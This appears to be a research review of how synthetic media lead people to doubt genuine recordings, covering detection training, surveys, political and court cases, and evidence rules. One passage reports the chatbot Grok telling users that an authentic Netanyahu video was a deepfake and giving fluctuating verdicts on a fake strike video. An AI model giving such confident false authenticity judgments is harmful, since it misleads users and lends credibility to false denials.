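These averages correspond to a rise in d' from about 1.3 to 1.5 in the first sample and from about 1.4 to 1.8 in the second. That means people became better at telling fake images from real ones, which none of the plain warnings achieved.

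Geissler and colleagues also write in their abstract that the training worked "while maintaining trust in real images", but the evidence for this is weaker. They tested whether accuracy on real images stayed within five percentage points of the untrained group's, and the result was inconclusive. In the first sample, the data for illustrated tips are compatible with anything from a gain in accuracy of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. In the second sample, turning the same tips into a game with a timer and points improved detection of fakes but cut accuracy on real images from 83% to 75%. A short explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference to detection in either sample.

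The benefit may also be temporary. Two weeks later, people in the first sample who had seen the illustrated tips were no longer significantly better at spotting fakes, though those in the second sample still were. This advice will also become less useful as generators stop making the mistakes the tips describe, such as drawing extra fingers. Guo and colleagues point out that some newer generators already write coherent text.

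Another method, which psychologists call inoculation, depends less on visual flaws. It shows people mild examples of manipulative techniques so that they recognize them later. Researchers have disagreed about whether it makes people better at judging what is true or just more suspicious. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a test of a popular online inoculation game, reports that players became more likely to judge tweets false but hardly better at telling true from false. It also cites an earlier re-analysis of five experiments that came to the same conclusion.

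The larger body of data favours inoculation. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable information from misinformation. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes their conclusion that the method can spread without "breeding generalized distrust". Its benefit in everyday use is less certain. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) titled their test *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Inoculation also teaches people to notice cues such as emotional language, which would not expose a calm, well-made deepfake.

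### When a warning is worth its cost

As the earlier base-rate example showed, extra doubt can do more good than harm where fakes are common enough. The trials make it possible to estimate how common they would have to be. Let G be the gain on each fake item, meaning how much less people believe it, and L the loss on each real one. If p is the share of items that are fake, and the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, the message pays off when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. The break-even share of fakes is therefore:

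p = L / (L + G)

The trials use different scales, but the units cancel out.

| Message | Gain on fakes (G) | Loss on real items (L) | Break-even share of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake warning above a video (Ternovski and colleagues, first experiment) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 59% |
| General tips (Guo and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 48% |
| Usual news coverage of misinformation, United States | 0.142 | 0.125 | 47% |
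| AI-image tips (Guo and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 41% |
| Illustrated tips, first sample (Geissler and colleagues) | 13 points | 4 points | about 23% |
| Usual fact-check, United States | 0.352 | 0.106 | 23% |
| Illustrated tips, second sample (Geissler and colleagues) | 12.6 points | 0.2 points | 2% |

These figures are rough because small errors in L change the result a lot. If the illustrated tips lowered scores on real images by 9 points, which is consistent with the first sample, their break-even share would be about 41%.

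If 5% of what people see is false, as Acerbi and colleagues assumed for news, only the last row shows a net benefit. The American fact-check would then be worthwhile only if believing a false claim did almost six times as much harm as doubting a true one, which is plausible for some falsehoods, such as a bogus cure. In some settings, more than 5% of what people see is false. Tulin and colleagues note that more scepticism may be desirable in a crisis, when false reports multiply. Someone browsing an account that posts mostly AI-generated war footage would benefit even from a crude warning. But the same warning sent to everyone would reach many more people who are looking at real footage.

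Part of the measured loss may come from how researchers design their trials. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that general scepticism can be an artefact, for instance when a study contains more false items than true ones. This could apply to the trial of illustrated tips, in which ten of every fifteen images were fake. But an excess of false items cannot explain most of the other losses, because Guo and colleagues used equal numbers of real and false headlines, participants in the three-country experiment rated more true statements than false ones, and the only clip in the Romney experiment was real.

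Better detection does not necessarily make accusations of fakery more reliable. Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to calculate the chance that an accusation is correct from the share of fakes a person catches, the share of real items they wrongly accuse, and how common fakes are. If 5% of images were fake, untrained people with the accuracy found in Geissler and colleagues' first sample would be right in about 17% of their accusations. After the illustrated tips, they would be right in about 16%, because they would catch more fakes but also accuse more real images. In the second sample, the figure would rise from about 18% to 20%. If half of all images were fake, about four in five accusations would be correct in either sample, with or without the tips.

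## Surveys and pooled studies: is disbelief widespread, and is it growing?

An experiment can show that a fake or a warning makes people doubt a genuine clip, but it provides little evidence of how doubtful the public already is. Measuring that requires pooled data from many studies or surveys of whole populations. Measuring whether doubt is growing requires asking the same question over several years, and very few pollsters have done this for images or video.

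### A slight lean towards "false"

The largest pooled study, Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 articles, in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news items. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d, a different measure from d'). They were also somewhat better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay call this difference a scepticism bias.

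The bias toward doubt is small. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the unweighted average rating was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. Perfect ratings would have been 1 and 0, so participants were off by 0.40 on true news and 0.36 on false news. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual answers Pfänder and Altay had, 59% doubted true news more than they believed false news, while 35% did the opposite.

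The lean also varied with how researchers asked the question. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, about 0.2 in those with yes-or-no answers, and close to zero in those with a seven-point scale.

### Why the lean is poor evidence about synthetic media

Nearly all of the false items were real-world falsehoods that fact-checkers had identified, and most of the results came from headlines without a picture. Participants judged whether a story was true, not whether a recording was authentic. They also knew they were judging accuracy, and they saw far more false news than they would in ordinary life.

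Whether people seem sceptical or gullible also depends on which false headlines researchers choose. Suppose a person accepts 60% of true headlines, and so wrongly rejects 40%. If the false headlines are blatant and the person accepts only 20% of them, the person looks sceptical, because they wrongly reject a larger share of headlines than they wrongly accept. If the false headlines are subtle and the person accepts 50% of them, the same person looks gullible, even though their responses to the true headlines haven't changed.

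The choice of headlines seems to have affected the results. Three of the articles used headlines from news sites as they appeared, rather than falsehoods that fact-checkers had already exposed. Their 10,170 American participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than participants in the other studies, and they leaned towards believing what they read.

The lean toward disbelief was 0.23 for plain headlines, 0.45 for headlines with a picture, and 0.56 for headlines with a picture and an introductory sentence. The higher figures may reflect the social media format rather than distrust of images, because the studies with pictures often imitated a Facebook post, and people say they trust news less on social media. The figures also come from different studies, so the pictures may have had nothing to do with the difference.

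### Doubt about the other side

Politics had a larger effect than any of these features. Pfänder and Altay found that participants leaned towards "false" when news suited the other side's politics (0.58), but showed no significant lean in either direction when it suited their own (−0.20).

A survey about the war in Ukraine shows the same pattern more sharply. In April and May 2022, about 1,000 people in each of 19 countries, mostly in Europe, rated ten written claims about the war, some true and some false. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory to analyse the answers of all 19,037 respondents. Discrimination, the chance that a person rates a random true claim above a random false one, averaged 0.615, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average response bias, c, was +0.41, a clear lean towards answering "false".

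That average combines very different results for claims that favoured Russia and claims that opposed it. The last two columns of the table give rough acceptance rates, calculated from the scores using the standard bell-curve assumptions.

| Claims | Discrimination | c | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring Russia | 0.66 | +0.66 | about 36% | about 17% |
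| Opposing Russia | 0.66 | +0.04 | about 60% | about 37% |

People were equally good at judging claims that favoured Russia and claims that favoured the other side in the war, but they leaned heavily towards "false" only when a claim favoured Russia. This difference shrank or reversed in Greece and Serbia, where people were least sceptical of pro-Russian claims. Generalized disbelief should affect claims on both sides, but these people mostly doubted one. They were often right to doubt it, though they also rejected true claims that helped Russia.

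People who relied more on social media for political news were also less sceptical of the claims, and people who used television or newspapers more showed a similar lean towards "true". If seeing fakes online caused general disbelief, heavy users of social media should have been more sceptical. But people who distrust what they see online may avoid it, and the survey took place before realistic AI video was widely available.

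Mubashir Sultan and colleagues pooled 256,337 judgements of headlines by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments run between 2006 and 2023. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?*, older adults, Democrats and people with stronger analytical skills were more inclined to answer "false". These groups were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, so a tendency to answer "false" is not always a sign of poor judgement. However, people with stronger analytical skills were more inclined to believe news that suited their political side.

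The strongest influence was familiarity, since people tended to believe headlines they remembered seeing before. A newly leaked recording has no such advantage.

### Falling trust and steady worry

Trust in news has fallen. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveys almost 100,000 people online in 48 countries and territories for its annual *Digital News Report*. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% of people trusted the news in 2026, and that trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

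The Philippines had the largest fall in trust in news, to 28%, which makes it a useful place to look for a link with fakes. VERA Files, a Filipino fact-checking organization, reports that 66% of people there said they were concerned about what is real and fake online, compared with 67% a year earlier, so an increase in worry cannot explain the fall in trust. Most individual news brands kept roughly the same ratings as in 2025, and many were trusted by around 60% of people. Filipinos seem to have lost faith in "the news" in general while still trusting particular outlets, and people rely on outlets when deciding whether to believe a video.

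Neither figure measures disbelief in authentic material, because a person can worry a lot about fakes and still believe every genuine clip they see.

### Doubt about photographs and video

The most relevant repeated question comes from a poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), people rate how likely they are to consider information factual if it has certain characteristics, including "You have seen a photograph or video of it". The wording does not mention AI. For the latest round, AP-NORC surveyed 1,036 adults from its randomly sampled panel between 29 July and 10 August 2026. The 2020 and 2024 rounds were about the same size.

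The table shows the percentage who said they were "not too likely" or "not at all likely" to consider the information factual.

| Characteristic of the information | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have seen a photograph or video of it | 18 | 22 | 26 | +8 |
| Federal agencies have verified it | 26 | 31 | 35 | +9 |
| Scientists have verified it | 11 | 14 | 16 | +5 |
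| An academic institution has verified it | 18 | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| The media have verified it | 43 | 48 | 42 | −1 |
| It is based in data | 8 | 10 | 10 | +2 |

The eight-point rise for photographs and video is probably real, because chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about five points between two polls of this size. It is also larger than the rise for most other characteristics. The average rise across the ten others included in all three rounds was under two points, so doubt about visual evidence grew about six points more than doubt in general.

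But doubt about federal agencies grew just as much, and synthetic media are unlikely to be the reason. AP-NORC found that trust in the agencies had moved in opposite directions among Republicans and Democrats since 2024, which suggests a political cause. Strong belief in visual evidence also fell less than strong belief in science. The share who were extremely or very likely to accept something because they had seen a picture of it fell from 34% to 29%, which could be due to chance, while the share who were as likely to accept something because scientists had verified it fell from 63% to 49%.

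In 2026, 73% of survey respondents still said they were at least moderately likely to consider information factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it, down from 81% in 2020. Some of this added caution may be warranted, since fakes became more common in those six years. Respondents were also describing how they think they judge evidence, which may differ from how they react to an actual clip.

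Americans also did not find it harder in general to know what is true. The share who called this difficult was 30% in 2020 and 28% in both 2024 and 2026. But the share who found it easy to know whether election news was true fell from 38% to 30% between 2024 and 2026. The share who found it easy to learn how to register to vote also fell by eight points, from 71% to 63%, and deepfakes are very unlikely to have caused that drop. In addition, 2024 was a presidential election year and 2026 a midterm year, and midterms usually get less coverage.

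### Confidence in spotting AI video

Pollsters more often ask whether people think they can recognize AI-generated material. The answers vary so much with the wording that comparing different polls cannot reveal a trend. Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans* reports the result of a November 2025 poll. NORC asked a similar question in June 2024, and YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) includes another from April 2026.

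| Poll | Sample | Question about AI video | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, June 2024 | 1,071 | Do you agree that you are confident you can tell it from video taken by a human? | 25% agree, 45% disagree |
| Verasight, November 2025 | 1,000 | How confident are you in your ability to recognize it? | 71% at least "somewhat confident", 29% less |
| YouGov, April 2026 | 1,082 | How often could you tell it from a video of a real person? | 35% always or usually, 21% rarely or never |

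Differences in the questions and answer options may partly explain why measured confidence nearly tripled in 17 months and then halved in five. Verasight's 71% includes the 26% who chose "somewhat confident", the middle of five options. Without them the figure is 45%. In a Verasight poll a few months earlier, described in *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, 57% were at least somewhat confident. That poll asked about text, images or video together and offered "not sure" as an answer.

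By contrast, Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports that in surveys by the security company Malwarebytes, the share of adults who said they could no longer tell what is real rose from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. The 2026 survey covered 1,500 people in the United States and four European countries. A rise that steep in one year is hard to reconcile with YouGov's result, and Malwarebytes has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against online threats.

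People do worse in testing than the Verasight answers suggest. Participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' test of newer generators got only 60% of clips right, not far above chance. The two studies involved different people, so we can't tell how many of Verasight's confident respondents overestimated their ability. But people are prone to overrate their skill because they remember the fakes they noticed and don't learn about the ones that fooled them.

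Age differences also suggest that confidence doesn't match ability. In *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality*, a YouGov survey for the online magazine ZINE, 72% of Generation Z were confident that they could tell real from AI-generated content, compared with 53% of baby boomers. But in Sultan and colleagues' data, younger adults were worse than older adults at judging headlines.

ZINE's survey is unusual because ZINE asked people what they do when they cannot tell whether an item is real. Only 12% said they assume it is fake and 2% that it is real, while 52% said they search for confirmation and 23% that they ignore it and move on. ZINE's conclusion that "default skepticism" now defines life online goes too far, because the question was only about items people already found suspicious, and even then about seven in eight chose something other than assuming a fake. ZINE reasonably doubts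 that half the public checks, given how long checking takes. If many of those people just scroll on, uncertainty may usually lead people to ignore genuine footage rather than reject it.

### What a trend caused by synthetic media would look like

Disbelief caused by synthetic media should look different from a general loss of trust. Doubt should grow faster for recordings than for written reports from the same source. It should extend to authentic clips that favor the viewer's side, since partisanship explains doubt about clips that don't. It should also grow most among people who see the most synthetic media, and speed up as generators improve.

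The AP-NORC results partly pass the first of these tests, because doubt about photographs and video grew more than doubt about most other kinds of support. Doubt about photographs and video rose four points in the four years to 2024 and another four in the next two years. This is the expected acceleration, but with only three polls it could easily be chance. The published totals do not separate people who see a lot of AI video from people who see little, or clips that help one party from clips that help the other. Misleading edits and old footage with false captions, neither of which requires AI, could also have made people warier of photographs and video.

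A firmer answer would require showing authentic and fake clips to a new random sample of people every year and tracking how many of the authentic ones they accept as real. Each year's clips would have to be new, because familiar material is easier to believe, and as plausible as the previous year's. No published survey appears to have done this, so nobody has yet shown that synthetic media are making a whole population reject more genuine recordings.

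## Recorded cases in politics, war and the courts

Surveys measure people's attitudes to pictures and video in general, while disputes over particular recordings show what happens when somebody calls real footage fake and its authenticity matters. Some of these disputes start when someone with something to hide lies about a recording, which is the situation Chesney and Citron had in mind. In others, viewers or officials reject a genuine recording in good faith, sometimes because a detector or chatbot gave them a wrong answer.

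### Denials by people with something to hide

WITNESS, an organization that helps people use video to defend human rights, has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force since March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers can send the force suspicious recordings for specialists in media forensics to examine. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025) reports a talk in which Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, described some of the force's audio cases. In one, a politician dismissed published recordings as AI-generated, but they turned out to be real. In another, a walkie-talkie recording seemed to capture a military leader calling for the bombing of civilians, and the experts could not establish whether it was genuine. If it is genuine, the leader benefits from that uncertainty even without denying anything.

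Gregory did not name the politician, but a dispute in India followed a similar course. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the state of Tamil Nadu, said that two audio clips in which he seemed to criticize his own party were fabricated. Experts who tested the clips for the news site Rest of World judged one authentic and could not determine whether the other was. Within weeks Thiagarajan lost the finance ministry and moved to the information technology ministry. It is unclear whether he would have fared worse without the denial.

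### Genuine recordings that viewers and officials rejected

In 2021 police in Pennsylvania arrested a mother for harassment and accused her of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. The officer in charge warned that anyone with a phone and a grudge could do the same, and the story went viral. The videos later turned out to be real. McDermott Rees and Koenig, law professors who work on digital evidence, call this a perfect example of the liar's dividend. But that term refers to liars who benefit from doubt about real evidence, and the clearest error here was the investigators'. An officer who thinks forging a video takes only an app may see little need for proof that a video was forged. The person most obviously harmed was the mother, and Chesney and Citron's account of the liar's dividend does not cover people falsely accused of forgery.

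In two better-known cases, people doubted videos that presidents wanted them to believe. At the end of 2018 Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had been out of public view since a stroke, recorded a New Year's address. He looked so stiff that opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later a group of soldiers attempted a coup. Forensic tests found no sign of manipulation. The soldiers complained that the address had deepened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, which makes most sense as an objection if the video was real, although the episode is often described as a coup caused by disbelief. In January 2021 Donald Trump posted a video on his own Twitter account accepting that a new administration would take office, and some of his supporters decided it was fake.

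Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had more trouble proving that footage of him was real. In March 2026, during a war with Iran, rumours spread that he was dead. People looking for evidence pointed to a press conference on 12 March in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand. *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* (Tuquero) debunked the claim, and *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), a Greek article on the liar's dividend, attributes the apparent extra finger to a trick of the light on his palm. Netanyahu then released a video of himself ordering coffee, in which he held up both hands and invited viewers to count his fingers.

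The coffee added to people's doubts. Sceptics said that it should have spilled when he moved, that the cup stayed full after a large gulp, and that a computer screen on the counter showed the year 2024. They also said that his ring vanished in another video. According to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, people believed him less as he produced more evidence.

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, concluded that the video was real, mostly from evidence outside it. The coffee shop had posted its own pictures of the visit. The beams and shelves behind Netanyahu matched a video of the interior that a design studio had posted in September 2025. GetReal Security, a company that detects deepfakes, also found no sign of AI in the video's images or sound.

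Rini's point about corroboration explains why the café pictures helped more than another video from Netanyahu would have. Someone who thinks his office is forging videos will expect it to forge the next one too. By 2026 a fake could easily have had the right number of fingers, so even a perfect view of both hands would have proved little. The designers, however, had filmed the café six months earlier, with no idea that anyone would need their footage.

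Disbelief of this kind does not need AI, because people can also dismiss real footage by calling it old instead of calling it a deepfake. In October 2025 the American channel MSNBC showed large crowds at a protest in Boston. A draft Community Note, a type of correction that users can propose on X, dated the footage to 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the note was wrong and never won approval, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

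### Wrong answers from detectors and chatbots

Many people who doubted the café video asked Grok, the chatbot built into X. NDTV quotes one reply in which Grok said "This is a deepfake" and then claimed that no such event had taken place. A few days earlier, Grok had also backed the story about the six fingers, partly on the stated grounds that a search had found no matching original from a mainstream broadcaster. That is weak evidence about breaking news, because a genuine new recording may have no match online for hours.

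Grok has also described fake footage as real. After Israel's air strikes on Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a bombed airport drew almost 7 million views on X, and hundreds of users asked Grok whether it was real. Michigan Public (2025) found that the answers changed from minute to minute, from "likely shows real damage" to "likely not authentic". A user who wants a particular answer can keep asking until Grok gives it, then post a screenshot of only that reply.

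The same trick works with detectors, which are programs that estimate how likely a file is to be synthetic. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos, someone who runs a genuine video through three of them has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and with ten the chance is 40%. Real detectors tend to wrongly flag the same videos, so the true increase would be smaller. Βλαχάκης reports that different detectors disagreed about the café video and that one scored it "96.9% AI". A sceptic could quote a figure like that, which looks like a measurement, and ignore the other results.

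People can also fake the results of AI detectors. During the 2024 American election, an X user posted a video that appeared to show audio of a phone call from Joe Biden to Kamala Harris being run through a detector, which returned a 98% probability of AI. The post received 5 million views. According to *Disconnected from reality* (Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright, 2024), the company behind the detector said that the user had put in a different clip. Another post used a screenshot of a 92% score to dismiss a photograph of a Harris rally that several fact-checking organizations had found to be authentic. It is unclear whether the detector made a mistake or the user had given it another picture.

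Detectors also give false alarms to people who use them honestly. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video put forward as evidence in a legal case against protesters. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, explain that someone had blurred parts of the picture and circled an important detail in red. WITNESS's experts recognized both as ordinary editing. Without them, the defence could have used the detector's score to challenge the footage in good faith.

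Wartime footage is particularly difficult to verify. Wojciak and anlen point out that many detectors examine faces, which makes them ineffective on explosions, fires and night-time operations. By the time a recording reaches an analyst, apps may have compressed it several times or somebody may have filmed it off a screen, as happened with security footage of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran. Each copy loses some of the detail that helps distinguish real recordings from fakes.

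Wojciak and anlen also say that proving a recording authentic is much harder than proving it fake. One clear sign of synthesis can be enough to expose a fake, but finding no such sign may only mean that the forgery is good. An audio recording could also be the work of a human impersonator, which a search for traces of AI would miss. Analysts therefore need positive evidence that a recording is genuine. A linguist who was a native speaker of Spanish used rhythm and grammar to help authenticate a recording attributed to Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia. Such analysis requires scarce skills and takes much longer than making an accusation.

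An authentic picture can also mislead. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* describes a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier who seemed to be giving a Nazi salute. Detectors gave conflicting results, and analysts had to check the image by hand. The photograph was genuine, but its caption was false. The man was balancing on artificial legs.

### Real and fabricated images of the French riots

In October 2026 protests in France over living costs turned into rioting and looting, and Trump blamed Muslim migrants without evidence. On 21 October President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest. "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France," he said. ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) reports that he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

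Both fabricated images and real footage of the riots circulated. One fabricated image showed an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly after rioters had robbed and stripped them. Summers, in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, found that it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks the output of some AI generators. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, cites reports by Reuters and Le Monde of fires, clashes with the police and livestreamed looting.

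Macron's remark was therefore true of some images, and in his reported comments he did not deny that the riots had happened. Nobody has shown that he called an authentic recording fake, so this is not an example of the liar's dividend. The remark may still have led people to doubt real images. Ternovski and colleagues found that a general warning about deepfakes made people doubt a real video as readily as a fake one, and a president who says that some images are false without identifying them gives much the same warning. A viewer who trusted Macron could not tell whether he meant the images of the couple or those of the burning cars. It is not known whether the remark helped him politically.

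### What researchers and fact-checkers have counted

Individual cases cannot show how often people reject authentic material. Jacobs and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tried to measure this during the 2024 election. In a random sample of 300 posts on X, YouTube and Reddit that discussed the election and mentioned AI, users who judged a specific item were wrong 52% of the time. They more often called real material AI-generated than mistook AI-generated material for real. Twomey and colleagues found a similar pattern in tweets about Ukraine, where users labelled real media as fake far more often than they correctly identified a deepfake.

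Like those tweets, the posts come only from people who were already discussing AI, so the 52% is weak evidence about voters in general. Some of the other figures are also unreliable. The article gives the share of users who had tried detectors or amateur investigation, among those who misjudged an item, as 13% in one place and 58% in another.

About 45% of posts that discussed AI without judging a specific item made sweeping accusations, for example that one candidate or party routinely used AI to deceive. These posts come closer to generalized disbelief because they implied that nothing from that side could be trusted. But the disbelief was directed at opponents rather than at video in general, as with the claims about Russia that Gehle and colleagues studied.

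In the first two years of WITNESS's response force, audio made up 64% of the cases, video 31% and images 5%, according to the organization's overview. Even advanced detectors failed to give reliable results in 36% of the cases, and in 33% the experts turned to other methods, such as examining a file's metadata or tracking the accounts that had posted it. The overview does not give the share of disputed items that proved authentic, which would be the most relevant figure here. The project's 2023 pilot provides an earlier, much smaller count. According to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, four of the six cases that the experts investigated in depth were audio fakes, so at most two can have been genuine.

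Wojciak and anlen write that mislabelling of authentic material as AI is growing even faster than AI manipulation. They are well placed to notice such a change but give no figures for it.

Even a full breakdown of the caseload would be easy to misread, because people send in only what puzzles them. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 clips in circulation are authentic and 50 are fake, and that journalists refer 1% of the authentic clips and 20% of the fakes. The experts would receive about 10 of each, so about half of their caseload would be authentic, although authentic clips outnumber fakes by 19 to 1 in circulation. If journalists became more nervous and referred 2% of authentic clips, the authentic share of the caseload would rise to about two thirds, even if the public's beliefs stayed the same.

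### The denials that nobody exposes

Cases like Thiagarajan's become known because somebody checks the recording. When a false denial succeeds completely, the public believes the recording was fake or remains unsure, so the case never appears on a list of examples.

Suppose 100 officials falsely claim that genuine recordings are fake. A witness or a second recording exposes the lie in 60 cases, and the other 40 lies are not exposed. Of the officials who are exposed, 10% keep their jobs, compared with 60% of those who are not.

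| | Exposed | Never exposed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denials | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Officials who keep their jobs | 6 | 24 | 30 |

A researcher who collects published examples sees only the column of exposed lies and concludes that lying fails nine times in ten. In fact 30 of the 100 liars get away with it, and the researcher has never heard of most of them. The missing cases are also the ones with no second angle, no witness and poor sound, where a denial should work best.

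Other kinds of selection exaggerate the problem. Reporters write about a prime minister who people think is dead, and ignore the thousands of clips that everyone accepted that day. The careers of the 30 survivors also prove little about whether lying helped, since some of them would have kept their jobs without it. Schiff and colleagues avoided both difficulties by deciding at random which politicians denied a scandal. Their experiments are better evidence than the recorded cases that a false denial can help the denier. The recorded cases show more about how such disputes unfold once journalists, experts and opponents join in.

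### The deepfake defence

In court, a person who calls a recording fake has to persuade a judge or jury who will also hear the other side. Guy Reffitt was tried for his part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and his lawyer suggested that some of the incriminating evidence might be a deepfake. A jury convicted him in March 2022. The jurors had more than recordings to rely on, because Reffitt's son, who had secretly taped him at home, testified against him.

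Russia tried unsuccessfully to discredit a photograph used as evidence at the European Court of Human Rights, in a case brought against it by Ukraine and the Netherlands. A Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, had posted the photograph, which showed him in front of a column of tanks. Investigators had used it to place his unit near Pavlovka, a site linked to Russian artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. The photograph existed in two versions, one with a number visible on a tank and one without. Russia argued that the difference suggested forgery, pointed to a faint halo around Tarasov, and said the whole column might be copies of one vehicle.

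According to Just Security, a website on law and security, Tarasov himself had replaced his original profile picture with the version that lacked the number. In November 2022 the court accepted this explanation and held that signs of "potential" fakery fell well short of proving fabrication. Russia's argument was stronger than a bare denial, since somebody had altered one version. It failed because the alteration had an innocent explanation and did not affect the rest of the picture.

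These cases come from a review of international and domestic case law by the TRUE project, which studies trust in recordings that ordinary people make and that later serve as evidence. By 2024 its researchers had found such defences to be relatively rare. Lawyers challenged recordings in many ways but seldom suggested that AI had made them. (Tesla's lawyers did so in 2023.)

The review predates the video generators of 2025. It also relies on case law, which mainly records disputes that reached a judge, so it can miss videos that were never offered as evidence. A prosecutor may leave out an anonymous video to avoid a long fight over it, and an activist may not offer one because they cannot afford an expert. TRUE's researchers and their colleagues at WITNESS worry about activists in this position, because the people who document abuses often have the least money to prove that their footage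 is real.

Under the earlier model of denials, the deepfake defence may fail at trial partly because nearly everyone who stands trial denies the charge, so jurors learn little from a denial. The specific claim that a recording is a deepfake is still unusual, so for now jurors might take it more seriously. The threat of a perjury charge does little to deter false claims of this kind, because a lawyer can suggest that a recording might be fake without anyone swearing that it is.

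### Rule 901 and the proposed changes

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a recording in an American federal court must produce enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the recording is what the party says it is. The judge does not have to be convinced that it is authentic. Testimony from someone who saw the events is usually enough, as is testimony from someone who knows the voice in a voice recording. If the judge admits the recording, the other side can still argue that it is fake, and the jury decides.

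This standard is low enough that a party can't keep out a genuine recording merely by calling it a deepfake, but a court applying it would also admit a cloned voice that deceived an honest witness.

The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for recordings that AI may have fabricated. A party alleging fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that AI fabricated the recording. If it did, the party offering the recording would have to show the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

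Suppose a judge thinks a recording is 40% likely to be authentic, but accepts that a reasonable juror could disagree. Under the present rule, the jury would hear it. Under the draft, the jury would still hear it if the defence had only pointed out that deepfakes exist, as in Reffitt's trial, but the judge would exclude it if the defence produced actual evidence of fabrication. The draft would therefore not help a party who made an unsupported denial. It could still keep out an authentic recording, for example if a detector had produced a false alarm and the person who filmed the scene was dead or in hiding.

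The committee kept that draft in reserve without releasing it for public comment. In August 2025 it published another proposal, Rule 707, with comments due by February 2026. Under Rule 707, machine output presented without expert testimony, such as a program's estimate of how a crash happened, would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to expert witnesses. The rule would probably cover a detector's score, so a lawyer could not simply hand the jury a printout reading "96.9% AI". Changes to the federal rules need approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to object. Neither proposal was in force in December 2026.

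Just Security's contributors are wary of making recordings harder to admit as evidence. They prefer guidelines on what should accompany a recording, such as its metadata, how and where it was found, and who has handled it since, and they helped to write a guide for judges that takes this approach. It would have suited the Tarasov photograph, because the history of the profile picture resolved a question that examining the halo could not.

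### Jurors and reasonable doubt

Rules on admitting evidence matter less if jurors then disbelieve what they see. UKRI's *Can deepfakes undermine justice?* raises this worry about trials for mass atrocities, and the TRUE project is studying it. The project's psychologists are testing which features of a recording and its viewer affect how believable it is. The project also uses mock trials to study how groups of lay people reason about recordings and which words they use when they trust or distrust one.

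A small doubt could change the verdict in a criminal trial. In the earlier example of the mayor, a denial lowered a viewer's belief in guilt from 96% to 88% when fakes were very rare. That drop would hardly matter to a voter, but a juror who needs to be 90% sure would convict before the denial and acquit after it. Unlike participants in the online experiments, jurors also hear cross-examination and argue with one another, and either could remove a doubt or spread it to the whole jury. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give several mock juries the same authentic recording, have the defence call it a deepfake before only some of them, and compare the verdicts and each juror's opinion before and after deliberation.

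## Cases where evidence about AI systems was faked, denied or doubted

A company whose AI product has failed may also benefit if people doubt the evidence. A bystander's phone recording can expose a politician's false denial, but often only the company that built an AI system has a full record of what the system did.

### Forms of evidence and who can check them

| Evidence | How easy it is to forge | Who can check it |
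|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or chat log | Very easy, since changing the text on a web page takes seconds and needs no AI | The chatbot's developer, if it kept the conversation |
| Video of a vehicle or robot | Easy for a short clip, harder if it must match a known place and time | Witnesses, owners of other cameras, and whoever holds the machine's data |
| Incident report | Easy to write, but harder to sustain once somebody asks for names and dates | Police, regulators, courts and reporters |
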